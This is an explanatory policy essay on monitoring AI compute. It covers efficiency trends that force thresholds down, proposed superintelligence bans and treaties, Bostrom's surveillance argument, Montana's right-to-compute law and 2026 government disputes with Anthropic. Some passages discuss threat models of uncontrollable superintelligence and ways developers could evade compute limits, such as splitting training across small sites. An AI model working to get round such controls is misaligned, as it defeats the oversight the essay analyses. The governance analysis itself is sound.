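General access to content is the hardest form of monitoring to defend. In 2015 the Court of Justice said that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life, which means no competing interest can justify it. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, considered a Russian order that the messaging service Telegram help decrypt the messages of certain terrorism suspects.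 The court found the order disproportionate because Telegram could not comply without weakening encryption for all its users. A law that made providers give access to data protected by confidential computing would meet the same objection, unless the providers could open one customer's data without making everyone else's less secure.

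## Could monitoring spread to more people and other purposes?

American courts are most likely to accept monitoring that covers a few large companies and collects little about them. Critics expect neither limit to last, because they think that thresholds will fall until the rules reach ordinary computer owners, and that officials will find new uses for records and powers created for AI safety.

Whether a training-compute threshold has to fall depends on the purpose of the rule. The EU and California use theirs to identify developers who are probably near the front of the field. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold each year, so a legislature that wants reports only from the leaders can raise its threshold over time. But the threshold in a law meant to stop anyone from building a model with a certain dangerous ability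 has to fall, because researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute.

### How fast would a threshold have to fall?

Suppose that a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, would need:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 7,900 years

If the compute needed falls by a factor of f every year, then after n years the same chip would need:

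7,900 ÷ f^n years

With f = 3, one chip would need about 33 years after five years of progress, and just over one year after eight years. The factor of three comes from a 2024 study of language models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that, at that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 179 models' scores on 38 standard tests to rate the models on a single scale. They then looked at three families of Llama models to see how much the rating rises with the logarithm of training compute, and found an average slope of 0.168. The best models' ratings were also rising by 0.297 a year beyond what extra compute could explain. Dividing one number by the other gives the yearly saving:

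f = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The slope differed so much between the three families that Ho and colleagues could not rule out any figure from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest recent estimate is about 60, from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

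| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time on one H100 after five years | Years until one H100 could do the job in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 250 years | 13 |
| 3-fold | 33 years | 8 |
| 6-fold | 1 year | 5 |
| 10-fold | 4 weeks | 4 |
| 60-fold | 5 minutes | 2 |

A sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency is a reasonable central estimate. Chip performance per dollar is also improving by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI. Together, the two trends would cut the price of the training run from about $520 million to roughly $9,000 in five years. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the price would still fall to about $290,000.

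There are good reasons to doubt that the trend would continue down to one chip, so the bottom row of the table shouldn't be taken literally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain may have been only 20-fold for a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP. Memory is another obstacle. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while the weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Developers also achieve some of the savings by training small models on the output of large ones, which would be harder if a law had stopped anyone from building the large ones.

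AI now does part of AI research. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development.

A rule meant to block a fixed ability would therefore probably have to cover universities and small companies within a decade, but it is much less certain that the rule would ever have to cover home computers.

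### What a ban would require officials to watch

Some campaigners want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department.

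In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar write that the department would monitor leading systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Only a small group of companies can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, but another part of the bill would apply to far more people. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed any of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models that leading companies already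 have.

A ban on possession also changes whom officials have to monitor, because anyone who downloads a model possesses it, however little computing power they own. If a downloadable model had one of the traits, officials would have to look for copies on ordinary computers to enforce the ban strictly. The sponsors' summary doesn't explain how they would do this. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against AI that designs and builds better AI. Enforcing that bill would presumably require officials to monitor research inside the leading companies, but not everyone's downloads.

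In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe the monitoring they want in far more detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. The United States and China would lead their proposed treaty.

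| What the treaty would cover | Limit | What officials would see |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Banned above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22 | All training code and data, and copies of the model on request |
| Groups of chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Location, type, quantity and serial numbers, updated every 90 days |
| Use of those chips | No large-scale training | Declared workloads, power and network readings, and whatever inspectors and cameras record |
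| Research | Work that advances general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify | Interviews with researchers, intelligence and whistleblowers' reports |

Monitoring under the treaty would cover all five levels of information, including content. Inspectors would have supervised access to training data that might contain medical records, although the treaty would require logging and protection against copying.

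Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly because very few individuals own so many and because 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A university department could easily exceed the limit, and might then have to move its chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

The 16-chip limit would have to fall if algorithms kept improving. Using the threefold estimate, Scher and colleagues calculate that the smallest monitored cluster would have to shrink threefold each year. It would fall below one chip in three years, or in two at the sixfold rate. They expect that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them and consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an earlier proposal, would likewise let an international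 agency lower the limit on computation to offset better algorithms.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would avoid monitoring consumer computers by restricting research that makes AI training more efficient. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited kinds. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could keep track of them. In effect, the treaty would protect the privacy of ordinary computer owners by monitoring scientists instead. That may be easier to enforce, but banning the publication of research limits free speech more directly than counting chips does. In the United States, the ban would face objections at least as strong as those Bernstein and Junger raised against the encryption rules.

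Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, with few ways to stop them from ruling permanently. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and would obey whoever built it. It is much weaker for readers who doubt either assumption, because they would definitely give up some liberty to prevent a loss that might never happen. The draft treaty also leaves some power where it is most dangerous. Military and intelligence data centres could receive lighter inspections than other sites. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days, and the American and Chinese governments could make the change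 last without a vote in any legislature.

### Bostrom's last resort

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning to its logical conclusion in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which concerns dangerous technology in general. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (both beneficial and harmful). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, and nobody knows how to undo an invention.

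As an example of a black ball, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from simple materials. Governments can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, and people's motives vary so much that a few would want to cause mass destruction. Even one person in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

According to Bostrom, countries could stop developing the technology or try to ensure that nobody wants to misuse it, but neither approach is likely to work completely. The remaining option is extremely effective policing that stops attacks before they happen, combined with global governance to make every country take part. In the most extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI reviews the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious.

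Bostrom does not recommend building such a system now. The paper warns that even preparing one could create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on. To reduce the risk, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates, and giving each official only the information they need.

Bostrom's argument applies to AI only if many people could build or run a model capable of mass destruction and no defence worked in time. Nobody has shown that AI meets both conditions. But the argument can support modest monitoring today. If officials can prevent a dangerous model by watching a few large data centres, they may never have to choose between mass destruction and watching everyone. Critics usually describe monitoring large data centres as the first step towards Bostrom's world, but on this reading it is a way to avoid that world.

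### Is it enough to watch the largest sites?

For now, the largest data centres have far more computing power than small users. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one, in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At the speed assumed above, it could perform 10^26 operations in about two days, while 16 H100s would need almost 500 years. A government that wants to know what the most capable models can do therefore has no reason to monitor small users.

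The large sites also give advance warning. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, somebody with a hundredth of a leading company's compute can match its model after about two and a half years:

log 100 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2.6 years

At the threefold rate, the delay is just over four years. During that time, officials could test the leading model and companies could repair weaknesses it revealed. But watching only the largest sites would not prevent others from eventually building an equivalent model.

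Barnett, who also works at MIRI, examines when this approach would stop working. Better algorithms could make it possible to train dangerous models on small clusters. Developers could also learn to train one model across many small sites, each below the limit. Governments might respond by asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns in data transfers, or by giving the task to intelligence agencies. Either measure would intrude on people who have nothing to do with AI.

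The approach could also fail suddenly, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If someone stole or published the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model, officials would have to monitor small clusters that only ran models. Barnett considers the release of such a model almost impossible to reverse and recommends preventing its training.

Even then, governments would not have to monitor every home. Barnett thinks that if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible. A legislature could accept that and spend its money on defences, such as better screening of DNA orders. Monitoring would spread to the whole population only if the government kept trying to prevent such training after that had stopped being practical.

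### Old powers, new purposes

Monitoring can also spread without any change in the threshold, through function creep, which is the use of a power or database for purposes other than the one it was created for. For example, Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the government obtain business records relevant to terrorism investigations, and officials secretly used it to collect records of millions of Americans' calls in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) a federal appeals court held that Congress had not authorised it. The records showed who had called whom and for how long, but not what they said, so limiting what a law lets the government collect to identity and quantity does not by itself prevent misuse.

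An update could give the scanners discussed earlier new targets, and governments could similarly use chip monitoring for new purposes. A register of the largest customers shows a government which companies are building leading models, and therefore which ones to pressure.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued against proposals to license the development of advanced models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). His main objection was that licensing would concentrate power. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If regulators demand that guarantee, he argued, they will end up denying the public the full model and leaving them with a restricted product, while governments and large companies keep full access. If AI turns out to be very powerful, he warned,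 this will give a small group enormous power over everyone else. Howard would instead regulate harmful uses and let many people study the models and build defences.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) without assuming that AI will become so powerful. They criticise "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain capable models. Knowledge of how to build them is already widespread, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to keep the policy working. Limiting access would also leave fewer suppliers, so a fault in one widely used model could affect many products. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents, whoever has the models.

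Both arguments are strongest against licences and bans, because a company that only has to report its chip-hours can still build its model, publish it and compete. Narayanan and Kapoor support measures that help officials learn about risks, such as transparency requirements and incident reporting. The comparison with a pen is the weak point in Howard's argument, because defenders may not have time to act if a published model makes a biological attack much easier. The more serious worry about reporting is that it might turn into licensing once officials know whom to license.

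### The right to compute

Some legislators have tried to prevent such monitoring from spreading. In 2025, Montana passed the first "right to compute" law, the Montana Right to Compute Act. It allows state and local authorities to restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Lawmakers in other states, including New Hampshire and Ohio, have proposed similar protections.

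The exceptions matter as much as the right. The Act lists several examples of a compelling interest:

- making sure that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI "develops a risk management policy"
- "addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public"
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping "common law nuisances created by physical datacenter infrastructure", such as noise

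The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could argue that preventing a catastrophe also counts. The state would still have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. A ban on owning more than 16 H100s would have trouble passing that test. The test might not apply to a duty to report very large training runs, because a company that files a report can still use its chips.

The Act protects Montanans more from their state government than from the federal government, because a state law cannot override a valid federal one. The federal government holds most of the powers that critics fear, including control over exports and defence contracts, and in 2026 it used two of those powers against the AI company Anthropic.

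### Two disputes with Anthropic

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

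This is good evidence for the critics' general point, because Congress wrote the export-control law for goods and technology going abroad, and officials used it to take a product off the market without a new vote. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about relying on a few suppliers, since one decision cut off every customer of both models for almost three weeks.

But the Commerce Department did not need a register of chips or a report of chip-hours to find Anthropic, one of the best-known AI companies in the world, so the case isn't evidence that monitoring of computing leads to control. Better information might even have allowed a narrower response. If a clear law had let officials test the models before release, they could have asked for particular changes earlier. They could also have used that access to delay a company they disliked.

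The Pentagon dispute concerns that second possibility more directly. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

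On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

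A military has real reasons to worry about software that its supplier can change, and the rulings don't show that every use of such powers is retaliation. But they do show how much depends on the wording of the law. Officials who lose under one statute may win under another, and a company can spend months in court while the designation affects its business. An AI developer that depended on the same government for a charter, export licences and approval of its training runs might decide not to object to surveillance at all.

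Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative opinion column, raises a related objection to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous, but predicts that politics would influence a department that decides which systems may go ahead. People on the left who fear the present administration and people on the right who fear the next one can both make this argument.

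### Which safeguards would limit the spread?

Requiring a warrant to look at content would protect data, code and models from police and intelligence agencies. The requirement should be in the monitoring law itself, because courts have not settled every question about data stored with a provider. But it would not cover records of identity and quantity, which were enough for the telephone programme. The limit on access suggested earlier would protect those records better, because only one office could use them without a court order. Keeping that office separate from the Pentagon and from the officials who grant export licences would make it harder to punish a company for a dispute with another part of the government.

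Deletion dates don't rely on the good behaviour of future officials, because nobody can find a new use for a record that no longer exists. The drawback is that investigators sometimes discover an attack years later, when the records they need may be gone. A government could keep details of the few largest training runs for several years and delete everything else much sooner, including the records of customers who turned out to be below the threshold.

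Published counts let outsiders see whether monitoring is growing. A compute regulator could report each year how many companies it covers, how many requests for information it makes, how often it looks at content and how often other agencies ask for its records. Such figures have helped elsewhere. American intelligence officials reported that the FBI had searched for Americans' information in one foreign-surveillance database up to 3.4 million times in the year to November 2021. After criticism and new rules, the count fell to about 57,000 in 2023, partly because the counting method changed. By contrast, in November 2026 The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was withholding details of its scheme for testing models before release, without which outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies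 equally.

Counts can show how often officials used a power, but only an independent auditor who can read the files can judge whether they had good reason to. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, examined the telephone programme in 2014 and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress needed this information. But in January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left too few for it to start new work as a board. A compute auditor would be harder to disable if it answered to Congress, as the GAO does, or if courts appointed some of its members.

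Expiry clauses force legislators to decide again whether to keep a power. Congress renewed the power behind the telephone programme several times, including after Snowden's disclosures, but added new limits in 2015 and let the power lapse in March 2020. Renewal can become a habit, so an expiry date works best if the auditor has to report before the vote. An expiry date suits a duty to file reports better than a ban, because if a ban on large training runs lapsed over an unrelated quarrel in Congress, companies might rush to start the runs they had postponed.

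For compute, the most useful clause would probably be one that lets the regulator raise the threshold alone but requires a new vote by the legislature to lower it. Officials would then have to explain in public why a rule written for the largest developers should also cover universities or small companies. This would slow the response to a sudden improvement in algorithms, so the law could allow an emergency reduction that ended after, say, 60 days unless the legislature approved it. Even with that exception, the public would have more control than under the draft treaty.
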